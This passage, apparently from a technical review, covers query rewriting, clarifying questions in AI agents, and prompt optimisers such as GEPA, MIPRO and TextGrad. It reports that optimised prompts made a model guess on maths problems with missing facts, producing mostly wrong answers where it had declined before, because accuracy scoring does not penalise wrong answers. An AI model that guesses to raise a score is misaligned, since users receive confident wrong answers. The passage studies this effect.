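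The rewriting prompt in *MTRAG* (2025), a test of search in conversations, guards against this by telling the model to stay as close as possible to the user's last message, add no new terms, and return the message unchanged if it is already clear. These instructions would have kept "transfer" in the question about the retirement account.

### Adding to the question instead of replacing it

Developers can also keep the user's words and put the new text beside them. Most of the ten methods that Bigdeli and colleagues tested do this, which may explain why they did less harm than Kotte's rewrites on the same financial questions. With BGE, Kotte's rewrites cut the score from 0.391 to 0.357. The ten methods scored between 0.392 and 0.429, against 0.406 without rewriting, and six of them raised the score. But they used GPT-4.1, a much stronger writer than Kotte's Ministral 8B, so the comparison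 doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the original. Two of the methods, LameR and CSQE, gave the model the top ten results of a first search before it wrote. They scored 0.408 and 0.407, so reading some of the documents first avoided the loss but gained almost nothing.

*Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a competition on search in conversations, makes a more direct comparison. Searching with the user's last message joined to a rewrite by GPT-5.2 consistently worked better than searching with either alone. The rewrite supplied what the message left out, and including the original message preserved the user's exact phrasing.

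Sending several queries also avoids relying on one wording. In *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025), a model trained to write extra queries gained 6.7% on average when it went from one query to two, and less from each further query. Using several queries suits questions with several parts, which no single query fully covers. HotpotQA questions sent to Bing without rewriting were such poor queries that ChatGPT did better without searching.

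The case for leaving a question unchanged is strongest when it is complete, already uses the documents' vocabulary and goes to a strong search component. Kotte's financial questions met the first two conditions, and rewriting them lowered search scores by 9% on average. Results for vague questions are mixed. On a set of hard web searches, the best of ten rewriting methods raised BM25's score from 0.285 to 0.366, but another, which added keywords from ten differently worded prompts, lowered it to 0.270.

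Developers can find out whether rewriting helps on their own collection with fairly little work, because a search test needs only a list of relevant documents for each question, not written answers. They can take a few hundred logged questions and search with the original question, the rewrite, and the two joined together. The sample should include questions that already work well, since a rewrite can make their results worse.

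## What can rewriting not supply, and when should the system ask?

If a rewriter doesn't know the documents' vocabulary, a developer can let it read some of the documents. That doesn't help when only the user knows the missing fact, such as who the shop's manager counts as an "active customer".

### What a rewrite can add

Let θ stand for the missing fact, X for the request together with anything else the system can read, and X′ for the rewritten request. A model produces X′ from X and from what it learned in training, so X′ can't contain anything about this manager's θ that X didn't. Information theory has a general form of this result, called the data processing inequality. The best the system can do is pick the most probable reading, and its chance of being right is at most

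max P(θ | X), taken over all values of θ

Suppose 100 managers ask the same question about "active customers" in a quarter, and 60 mean customers who placed an order, 30 mean customers who logged in and 10 mean customers with an open account. A good rewriter will change the term to "customers who placed at least one order in the quarter", which is right for 60 of the managers. No rewriter can do better from the question alone. The rewrite also makes the mistake harder to catch, because the step that writes the SQL receives a precise definition with no sign that the original question was ambiguous.

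A rewriter can still usefully spell out likely defaults, since models already guess many conventional requirements correctly. If the missing fact is somewhere the system can reach, such as last quarter's report, the agent should look it up. Otherwise, only asking the user will help. *CAPTURE* (2026), which deals with personal assistants that must decide whether to trust an apparent change in a user's preferences, states formally that asking changes the information available to the agent, while a better decision rule only changes what the agent does with the information it has.

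### Optimising a prompt that lacks the facts

Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, tested this limit on tasks with a complete and an incomplete version. Their incomplete school maths problems keep only the final question. The snowball problem, for example, would become something like "How long will it take him to collect 60 snowballs?", without the boy's hourly rate or the melting. The incomplete medical questions lack important details about the patient, and the incomplete programming tasks omit some of the required behaviour.

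They ran two prompt optimisers on the incomplete tasks: GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues used on the Benedetti pipeline, and MIPROv2, an older one that also selects worked examples. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 mini in percent. "Declined" means the model didn't answer, usually reporting that information was missing. The model never declined a programming task.

| Prompt | Maths, correct | Maths, declined | Medical, correct | Medical, declined | Programming, correct |
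|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 1.1 | 94.6 | 87.7 | 2.1 | 33.9 |
| Incomplete, MIPROv2 | 4.2 | 49.3 | 86.4 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| Incomplete, GEPA | 1.2 | 15.8 | 87.9 | 2.7 | 34.1 |
| Rewritten with answer sheet, no guideline | 8.9 | 77.6 | 74.9 | 16.0 | 49.7 |
| Rewritten with answer sheet and learned guideline | 90.6 | 1.9 | 90.4 | 7.0 | 87.6 |
| Complete | 96.4 | – | 98.6 | – | 77.0 |

GEPA raised accuracy on the maths problems by only a tenth of a point, as expected with the numbers removed. With the original prompt, the model declined nearly every problem and answered about 4% wrongly, but with GEPA's prompt it answered about 83% wrongly. Accuracy scores both refusals and wrong answers as zero, so an optimiser that maximises accuracy is not penalised for making the model guess. With one point for a correct answer and minus one for a wrong one, the original prompt would have scored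 about −3 per hundred problems and GEPA's about −82. A developer who optimises a prompt on real user requests, some of them incomplete, should therefore use a score that penalises wrong answers.

The optimisers also did little for the medical and programming tasks, but before optimisation the model had hardly ever declined those requests, which look complete even when they aren't.

In the fifth row, Richter and colleagues used GEPA to write a guideline instead of a prompt. The guideline lists what a person should specify for a kind of task. The one for programming tells people to state, for example, whether a function changes its input and what it returns in edge cases. GPT-4.1 mini then played a user who follows the guideline. It received the incomplete request and the reference answer, and it wrote a fuller prompt for the model that solved the task.

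The reference answer to a maths problem includes the worked solution, so the simulated user could read the missing numbers there. During optimisation, a filter threw out prompts that copied too much of the answer's text or used phrases such as "the final answer is". Richter and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase could get past this filter. On the programming tasks, the rewritten prompts beat the complete ones by 10.6 points. Richter and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the "complete" descriptions, though details taken from the reference code could also explain the gain.

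The jump from 8.9% to 90.6% also overstates how much a guideline would help real users. The simulated user had standing instructions not to fill gaps from the reference answer unless explicitly told to, and the learned guideline could tell it to do so. A real user already knows the facts and needs only a reminder to mention them, but may forget, misremember or ignore the advice. No real users took part, and Richter and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound. The figures do show that the model could solve the problems once it had the facts, and that optimising the prompt did not make up for missing facts.

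### Why the gap goes unnoticed

A common way to detect an unclear request is to run it several times. If the model interprets it differently each time, the request is probably ambiguous, and the system can ask the user which interpretation is right. For code, a program can compare the samples by running them on the same inputs and grouping those that behave alike.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that this check misses many unclear requests. One task asks for a function that returns the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote functions that returned the largest number, while the task's tests expected the largest whole number. When all ten samples make the same choice, the check gives the same result as it would for a clear request.

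One study took 378 short Python tasks, made each one ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and drew ten samples per task from Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B. Depending on the model and the type of fault, all ten samples behaved identically on 50–73% of the tasks. On 23–55% of the tasks the samples agreed and were wrong, compared with 10–16% for the original descriptions. Samples disagreed more often on average than they did for the original descriptions, so checking for disagreement has some use, but agreement is weak evidence that the request was clear.

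The check's failures also affect the questions that depend on it. Richter and Papadakis simulated a system in which GPT-4.1 mini asks the user a question only when its samples differ. On the ambiguous tasks, this raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% for the original descriptions. In 23% of those tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking a question. The questions it did ask sometimes missed the point, because they can only address differences between samples. For example, if every sample shares the same basic misreading but they handle an empty list differently, the system asks about empty lists.

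More samples help, but slowly. If k samples all agree, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that the next one differs is below ε, provided that

k ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε)

If the model produces a particular reading of a task 1% of the time, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Sampling 378 tasks with Sonnet 4.5 cost about $1.30 at one sample each and would cost over $391 at 300 each. Even then, sampling can't find a reading that the model would never produce.

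Models can often recognise ambiguity when asked about it directly. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also flagged many clear ones. When given only the question, they nearly always answered it, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved passages, as RAG systems do, lowered that rate further, because passages about one film make the question look answerable. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones behave similarly in longer tasks.

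For example, Wen and colleagues tested research agents, including one built on GPT-5.4, on incomplete questions. The agents most often showed no sign of noticing the gap, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that didn't. Agents probably notice the worst gaps most easily, so this doesn't mean that stating assumptions is harmful. But stating an assumption in a finished report doesn't correct the report, and the user still has to run the research again.

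### What clarifying questions recover

The best evidence on asking comes from programming, where tests show whether the result works. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. GPT-4o shortened each one, which removed most of the error messages and code. Coding agents then worked from the short version alone, the short version with the chance to question a simulated user, or the full original. The simulated user had the full original and replied "I don't have that information" to anything not in it, except that it could also name the files that needed changing.

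When the prompt required agents to ask questions, every model did better than it did from the shortened report alone, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, two older Claude models reached up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. When agents were only told they could ask if anything was unclear, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened reports. Telling it that questions were critical to success cut this to 18%, and it asked needlessly about only 3% of the full reports. The same wording had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked, and made Llama ask about nearly everything. A line such as "ask if anything is unclear" therefore needs testing on the model that will use it.

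What the agents asked also mattered. The Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 learned about as much from four questions as Qwen did from six. DeepSeek-V2 sometimes asked about implementation details that someone reporting a bug wouldn't know.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model to choose better questions. They rewarded questions that the report hadn't already answered, that were specific to the problem, that the user could answer, and that asked for the kinds of information most closely linked to success. Error messages had the closest link. A separate coding agent then used the answers to work on 250 shortened reports.

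| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, full report instead | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model solved three more tasks than GPT-5, which could easily be chance, but it asked 41% fewer questions. The user could answer only about 37% of either model's questions. Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, nearly as low as with no questions at all.

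The learned guidelines can also serve as a checklist of what to ask the user. Richter and colleagues put them into the solving model's standing instructions and told it to request anything on the list that the user hadn't given. Over up to ten exchanges with a simulated user, this improved results by about 14 points on the maths problems and 33 on the programming tasks. A checklist doesn't depend on the model sensing that something is wrong, so it could catch gaps that go unnoticed when the model's samples agree.

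All these simulated users had the complete task in front of them and answered promptly and truthfully. Real users often don't know what they want until they see a result. In chat logs that Wen and colleagues collected from three junior researchers over two weeks, 176 of 203 rephrased questions contained information missing from the first version. The missing information included a limit such as a period or a place in 45% of those cases, a precise term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Missing limits and terms harmed the agents' reports most, so the system should ask about those first.

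### How early to ask

If an agent builds half a quarterly report on calendar quarters before learning that the manager meant financial ones, it has wasted that work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful during a run. They removed one piece of information from a task and gave it back at a fixed point, without waiting for the agent to ask. They counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. On short tool-calling tasks, the success rate was 0.80 when the agent knew the goal from the start and 0.40 when it never learned it. The rate was 0.78 when the agent learned the goal 10% of the way through the run and 0.50 when it learned it at 30%. Learning it at 70% gave no benefit.

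Answers about missing input data, such as which source to use, lost value more slowly, probably because the agent could find some of that data by exploring. On programming tasks, even a very late answer helped: agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, against 46% for those that never did. These programming results contradict the claim in Gulati and colleagues' abstract that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The groups are small, and the figures for short tasks come from 18 combinations of task and model.

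When the models could choose whether and when to ask questions on a set of office tasks, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### The cost of a question and the cost of a guess

Asking isn't free, so a system needs a rule for when it pays. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take theirs from decision theory. The agent assigns a probability b(θ) to each thing the user might mean. If U(θ, a) is the value of action a when the user means θ, then acting now is worth

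V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

For each possible question, the agent works out what it would believe after each possible answer and averages the value of acting on those beliefs. The question's value is that average minus V(b), the value of acting on its current beliefs. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the penalty for bothering the user, and otherwise acts.

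In the shop example, suppose a wrong figure wastes 60 minutes of the manager's time and each question takes three minutes to answer. The agent assigns a 60% probability to "active" meaning "placed an order" and an 80% probability to the manager meaning the financial quarter, and the two are independent. If the answers are always right, the expected losses in minutes are as follows.

| Choice | Chance the figure is right | Expected loss from a wrong figure | Time answering | Total |
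|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess both | 48% | 31.2 min | 0 | 31.2 min |
| Ask only about the quarter | 60% | 24 min | 3 min | 27 min |
| Ask only about "active" | 80% | 12 min | 3 min | 15 min |
| Ask about both | 100% | 0 | 6 min | 6 min |

Asking about both is clearly best, but asking about the currency probably isn't worthwhile. If the agent is 99% sure the manager wants dollars, a question would save 0.6 minutes on average and take three. With everything else settled, the break-even point is a 5% chance of being wrong, since 5% of 60 minutes is three. Users also give wrong answers, and *CAPTURE* allows for this by comparing the chance of a wrong guess with a penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer. If the manager's answers are wrong 10% of the time, the break-even point rises to 15%.

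The calculation is only as reliable as the probabilities the model supplies. If the agent has settled on one reading, as the coding models did, it might assign 97% to its definition and 99% to its quarter. It would then expect to lose only 2.4 minutes by guessing and wouldn't ask, although the real expected loss is still 31 minutes. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 tests, which covered a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Most of those tasks have a list of possible answers, such as 100 animals or 15 diseases. There is no such list of meanings for "active customer", and the agent assigns no probability to a reading it hasn't thought of.

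How much a question burdens the user also depends on who the user is. In *LHAW* (2026), agents completed 64.9% of their tasks' checkpoints when their prompt described the user as a supervisor, and 56% when it described a busy executive whom they should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Each question improved the results more with the executive, but the agents finished less work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person who oversees several tasks at once, so a question about one task uses up attention that another may need. An agent can also keep working while it waits for an answer. In the shop example, the agent could send its two questions at once and meanwhile find out which tables hold the orders.

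### Systems that write a fuller brief first

Some products ask questions before starting the job. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the research tool may ask clarifying questions and then drafts a research plan, which the user can edit before the work begins. The user can also interrupt the research to change its focus. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, describes an intermediate model that asks the questions and another step that combines the request and the answers into a more detailed prompt. Rewriting is much safer at that point because the user has already supplied the facts. Neither document reports how much these steps improve the results.

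Developers who call the research models directly have to build the steps that ask for missing information and expand the request, because the models start work on whatever they receive. OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook* includes an example in which one agent asks two or three questions and the system expands the request before the research starts.

A draft plan is useful even when the system asks no questions, because it states assumptions the system would otherwise make silently, so the user can correct them before the research starts. The manager can check a line such as "I will count customers who placed an order between November and January" in a few seconds. But the manager has to read the plan, and it may omit gaps the system hasn't noticed.

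Sometimes the system can answer every likely reading of a request instead of asking which one the user meant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests that for ambiguous requests a model should either ask one to three precise questions or present two or three plausible interpretations. Presenting several interpretations suits the shop well, since the agent can report $120, $200 and $300, each with its definition, by running two more database queries. It suits a research report much less, because a single run can take tens of minutes.

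## How do automatic optimisers rewrite the prompts of a pipeline?

A prompt optimiser can find instructions that make better use of the information the pipeline already receives, but it can't supply a fact that only the user knows. Optimisers differ mainly in how they write the next candidate prompt and how much information they take from each run.

### The problem in symbols

Write the prompts of a pipeline with k steps as Π = (π₁, …, π_k), so that k is 4 for the Benedetti pipeline. An optimiser looks for

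Π* = argmax over Π of E[ μ(Φ(x; Π), m) ], using at most B runs

As before, Φ is the system, x a task, m the marking information and μ the score. E is the average over every task the system will meet. One run means sending one task through the whole pipeline and marking the result.

Nobody can calculate E, so an optimiser estimates it from examples, and the estimate is noisy. If a set of prompts is right 60% of the time, its score on 300 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or 2.8 points. On 30 questions the standard error is 8.9 points. A budget of 7,000 runs could score 23 candidates on 300 questions each, or 233 candidates on 30 each. Using fewer questions lets the optimiser try more candidates, but makes it likely that the winner was lucky.

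*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) lists other difficulties: each prompt can be any text, the score covers only the final output and not the intermediate steps, and the optimiser can't look inside the model. Training a neural network is easier in this respect, because calculus shows how a small change to each weight would change the error. As Lee and colleagues point out, pipelines contain parts that calculus can't handle, such as searches and ordinary code. Prompt optimisers therefore have to propose new text and test it.

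### Write many instructions and rank them

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu et al., 2022) introduced the simplest loop, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which improves a single prompt. A model receives a few inputs with their correct outputs (five in the main experiment) and writes many instructions that could have produced those outputs. APE scores every instruction on a small random part of the training examples, drops the weak ones, and scores the rest on further examples until only a few remain. It then scores those few on the whole training set and keeps the one with the highest score.

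Dropping weak candidates early avoids most of the scoring runs. With 64 instructions and 130 examples, scoring everything would take 8,320 runs. If APE tests all 64 on ten examples, the best 16 on 20 more and the best four on the remaining 100, it needs only 640 + 320 + 400 = 1,360 runs. The risk is that a good instruction may score badly on its first ten examples by chance and be dropped.

On 24 small language tasks, APE's instructions for OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 0.810, while instructions written by people scored 0.749. Both scores are averages of only the middle half of the results, to limit the effect of outliers.

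Zhou and colleagues also had the model write variations on the best instructions, round after round. The best score hardly rose, so APE skips this step by default. The model writing the variations has no information about why the originals did well.

### Show the model its past scores

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gave the model that writes instructions a record of earlier attempts. Their program, OPRO, builds a prompt from three example problems and the 20 best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best and shown with their scores. The prompt also requests a different instruction with a higher score. OPRO collects eight new instructions from the model, scores them on training examples, and adds the best ones to the list for the next round.

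OPRO's main test used GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and Google's PaLM 2-L model. The already popular prompt "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%. OPRO's best instruction, found after 107 rounds, was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%. The published instructions are the ones with the best test scores, so these figures slightly overstate the method's performance. Most of the gain came early, since "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% on the training examples in round 6.

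A list of past prompts and their scores gives the model little to reason from, because similar prompts can score very differently. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports that smaller models in particular have trouble using long lists like this.

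OPRO also needs many runs. Its default of 200 rounds, with eight instructions per round and about 260 problems per instruction, requires more than 400,000 answers. That is affordable when each answer takes one call to a cheap model, but hardly affordable for a pipeline that makes four calls and two searches per question.

### Pass written criticism backwards

A score of 0 on the Benedetti question could mean a bad search query, a bad summary or a badly phrased answer. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the score with written criticism, which it passes back through the pipeline from the last step to the first.

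Suppose the Benedetti pipeline gives the wrong division. A model first writes a criticism of the answer. Another call receives the text that went into the answer, the answer itself and the criticism, and explains how the second summary should have been different. Further calls work back in the same way to the search query, which should have named Virtus Entella, and then to the instruction that produced the query. A final call rewrites the instruction to take account of the criticism. In general, the feedback on any piece of text v is

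feedback(v) = all of g(v, w, feedback(w)), for every text w made from v

where g is a model call that explains how to improve v. If the pipeline has n links between pieces of text, one backward pass takes at most n extra calls.

TextGrad takes its name from the gradient, the derivative used to train neural networks. A small enough step guided by a true gradient reduces the error, but following a written suggestion for changing a prompt may not. TextGrad therefore tests the new prompt on validation examples after each round and keeps it only if the score improves.

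In TextGrad's prompt experiments, GPT-4o wrote the criticism and the weaker GPT-3.5 did the tasks. Each experiment ran for 12 rounds, with three training examples per round. TextGrad raised accuracy on an object-counting task from 77.8% to 91.9%, while a DSPy optimiser that only adds worked examples reached 84.9%. The two methods tied at 81.1% on GSM8K and at 79.8% on a word-sorting task. Combining the worked examples with TextGrad's instruction raised accuracy on GSM8K only to 82.1%.

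### Search over instructions and worked examples

When *DSPy* appeared in 2023, developers mostly wrote a pipeline's prompts by trial and error and hard-coded them. In DSPy, an optimiser can fill in the prompt text instead. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built an optimiser called MIPRO on this framework, and DSPy now includes a later version, MIPROv2, which chooses an instruction and a set of worked examples for each step.

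MIPRO gets its examples by running training questions through the pipeline and keeping the traces whose final answers score well. It assumes that every step in such a trace worked properly and saves each step's input and output as an example for that step, so nobody has to write example search queries by hand. The assumption sometimes fails, because a pipeline can reach the right answer despite a poor query. MIPROv2 chose the Benedetti question, with its first summary and second query, as one of the examples for the second-search step.

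A model then writes candidate instructions for each step, using a summary of the data, a description of the pipeline and some of the saved examples. The optimiser only has to choose an instruction and a set of examples for each step. *HERO* (2026) ran MIPROv2 with 18 instructions and 18 sets of up to four examples. With that many options for each of four steps, there would be (18 × 18)⁴, or about 11 billion, combinations. The search method is the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which was used earlier to choose which of 19 requirements to keep in a prompt. It scores each combination it tries on a small random batch and periodically runs the one with the best average score on the full set.

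The table shows some of the original test scores, in percent, for Llama 3 8B with GPT-3.5 writing the instructions. In HoVer, a pipeline must find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. In "HotpotQA with rules", the required form of the answer depends on its type, such as person, date or place.

| Prompts | HotpotQA | HotpotQA with rules | HoVer | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.1 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 26.8 |
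| New instructions only | 36.8 | 14.6 | 33.1 | 25.8 |
| New examples only (random search) | 45.8 | 10.4 | 37.2 | 79.2 |
| Both (MIPRO) | 46.4 | 23.3 | 39.0 | 74.2 |

Worked examples accounted for most of the improvement on three of the four tasks. Instructions mattered more when the task had rules that a few examples couldn't show. On the heart disease task, where the model decides whether a patient has the disease, the original prompt gave no diagnostic criteria. The instruction writer couldn't infer them, but adding examples of correct diagnoses tripled the score from 26.8%. That original score is far below chance, so the examples probably corrected a consistent misreading of the task.

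MIPRO's weakness is that it writes all its candidate instructions before the search begins. If none of the candidates for the second-search step includes the rule about looking for missing facts, the search has to choose one without it.

### How GEPA works

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, came out in July 2025, and later work often uses it as the standard for comparison. It rewrites prompts throughout the search, as OPRO and TextGrad do, but it works from full traces and keeps several good versions alive at once. Agrawal and colleagues divide the examples into a training set, which supplies material for rewriting, and a validation set, which supplies only scores. GEPA begins by scoring the original system on the validation set and putting it in a pool of candidates. It then repeats these steps:

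1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool, using the selection rule described below.
2. It picks one step of that candidate to change, taking the steps in turn.
3. It runs the candidate on three random training questions and saves the traces.
4. A marking program scores each run and explains the score in words. For HotpotQA, the explanation lists the relevant documents that the pipeline has still not found at each stage.
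5. A language model receives the step's current prompt, the traces, the scores and the explanations, and writes a new prompt for that step.
6. GEPA runs the changed system on the same three questions and discards the new prompt unless the average score rises.
7. If the score does rise, GEPA runs the changed system on the whole validation set, records its score on every question and adds it to the pool.

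When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set. Since the original system stays in the pool, the result can't score lower than the original on that set.

In step 5, the model is told to write down any general strategy that worked and niche facts about the task, because the model that does the task may not have those facts later. The written explanations in step 4 are also an important addition. For example, after a failed Benedetti run, the model would receive the name of the article that the second search should have found and the query that failed to find it.

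On HotpotQA, with 300 validation questions, a rejected rewrite takes six runs and an accepted one takes 306. With Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA used 6,871 runs and requested 64 rewrites, which implies that about 20 of the 64 passed the three-question test and went on to the validation set.

Three questions make a crude test. If the old and new prompts each answer any question correctly half the time, independently, the new prompt beats the old one on three questions about 34% of the time by luck alone. If the new prompt is really better, with 70% accuracy, it still fails to win about 46% of the time. Real results are less random because both prompts face the same questions and tend to get the same ones right. Even so, the small batch can only filter out some of the bad rewrites with little compute, and the optimiser has to rely on the validation set to choose among the rest. Agrawal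 and colleagues found that most of GEPA's budget goes on validation.

### Why GEPA doesn't always pick the best candidate

GEPA chooses which candidate to rewrite next by checking which one does best on each validation question. Always choosing the candidate with the highest average can leave the search stuck on one good idea.

| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
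| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

GEPA first collects every candidate that has the top score on at least one question. A and D tie for the top score on question 1, A leads on question 2 and B leads on question 3, so all three qualify. GEPA then removes any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every question and better on at least one. A dominates D because both solve question 1 but only A solves question 2, so GEPA drops D.

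No candidate dominates B because only B solves question 3. A now leads on two questions and B on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. B and D have the same average, but B's prompt contains a lesson that A's lacks and D's apparently lacks too. A rule that always picked the candidate with the highest average would never return to B. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes candidates like B as task specialists, which GEPA's rule keeps available for further rewriting.

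Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's rule for choosing which candidate prompts to rewrite by changing only that rule. Over four tasks with Qwen3 8B, the original prompts averaged 48.8%. The average was 54.9% when the optimiser always rewrote the best candidate, 54.0% when it kept the top four, and 61.3% with GEPA's own rule.

GEPA can optionally combine lessons more directly by merging two candidates that descend from the same ancestor. If one has a better search prompt and the other has a better answer prompt, the merged system uses both. Merging raised the average score over six tasks from 65.2% to 66.4% with GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it from 54.9% to 52.4% with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that GEPA merged at the wrong times with Qwen3, since they used the same settings for both models.

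### From one line to a page

When GEPA optimised the Benedetti pipeline with GPT-4.1 mini, it expanded the instruction for the second search from nine words to about a page. The new instruction includes an explanation that the first search used the original question, that its results usually cover only one part of the question, and that the new query must find documents the first search missed. It also includes a warning against rephrasing the question or repeating what is already in the summary, and a suggestion to look in the summary for a related person, place or thing that could lead to the answer.

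The new instruction includes two examples. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should look for the region's population, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". If the summary describes a song and the question asks for its album, the query should look for the album. The Benedetti question is similar, since the summary names the club and the query must look for its division.

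The original instruction left out this requirement. The model could infer it from the data because the explanations listed the missing documents and the traces showed the queries that had failed to find them. MIPROv2's instruction for the same step is to write a "focused and precise query" that finds further information. It omits the fact that the first search used the original question, so it also lacks the warning against rephrasing that question, although MIPROv2's worked examples show what a good query looks like.

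The rise in HotpotQA accuracy from 38% to 69% can't be attributed to the search instruction alone, because GEPA also rewrote the prompts for the first summary and the answer. It left the prompt for the second summary unchanged. The answer prompt now asks for a nickname alone instead of a full sentence, and for a plain yes or no where that is enough. The expected answers in HotpotQA are short, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

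GEPA's prompts grow because each rewrite starts from the last one and usually adds to it. The Madeira query appears to come from a single training question. It is harmless as an illustration, but adding details like this can fill a prompt with material that doesn't help on other questions. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a coding agent grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, mostly through named lessons about individual tasks.

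### GEPA's original results

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. HotpotQA and HoVer require several searches. IFBench checks whether answers meet precise constraints, such as mentioning a word at least three times. In PUPA, a system must get help from an outside model without revealing the user's private details. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are mathematics tests.

The GEPA paper compares GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights instead of its prompts. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times, then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The table gives test scores in percent for Qwen3 8B. GRPO used 24,000 runs on every task, and MIPROv2 used about as many runs as GEPA.

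| Task | Original | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

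GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every task and GRPO on all but AIME-2025. The large gains came on tasks where the original prompt contained little information about what the pipeline needed, such as the search tasks and PUPA. On IFBench the gain was 1.7 points, or about five of the 294 test questions. GRPO's six-point lead on AIME-2025 is also uncertain, because the test has only 30 problems, each repeated five times, and the lead amounts to about two of them.

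Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 runs GEPA took to find its best prompt. Counting its whole budget, GEPA used about six times fewer runs on average. The comparison also favours GEPA because projects that train models with GRPO often use hundreds of thousands of runs, far more than GRPO had here. The results show that rewriting prompts gets more from a few thousand runs than reinforcement learning does, but not which would do better with a much larger budget.

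With GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights outside developers can't train in this way, the comparison was with other prompt optimisers.

| Optimiser | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | AIME-2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 38.0 | 47.8 | 46.3 | 78.6 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2, instructions only | 38.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 91.9 | 48.7 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
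| MIPROv2 | 58.0 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 83.4 | 51.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | 62.3 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 85.7 | 46.7 | 63.8 | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 69.0 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 94.5 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 65.2 |

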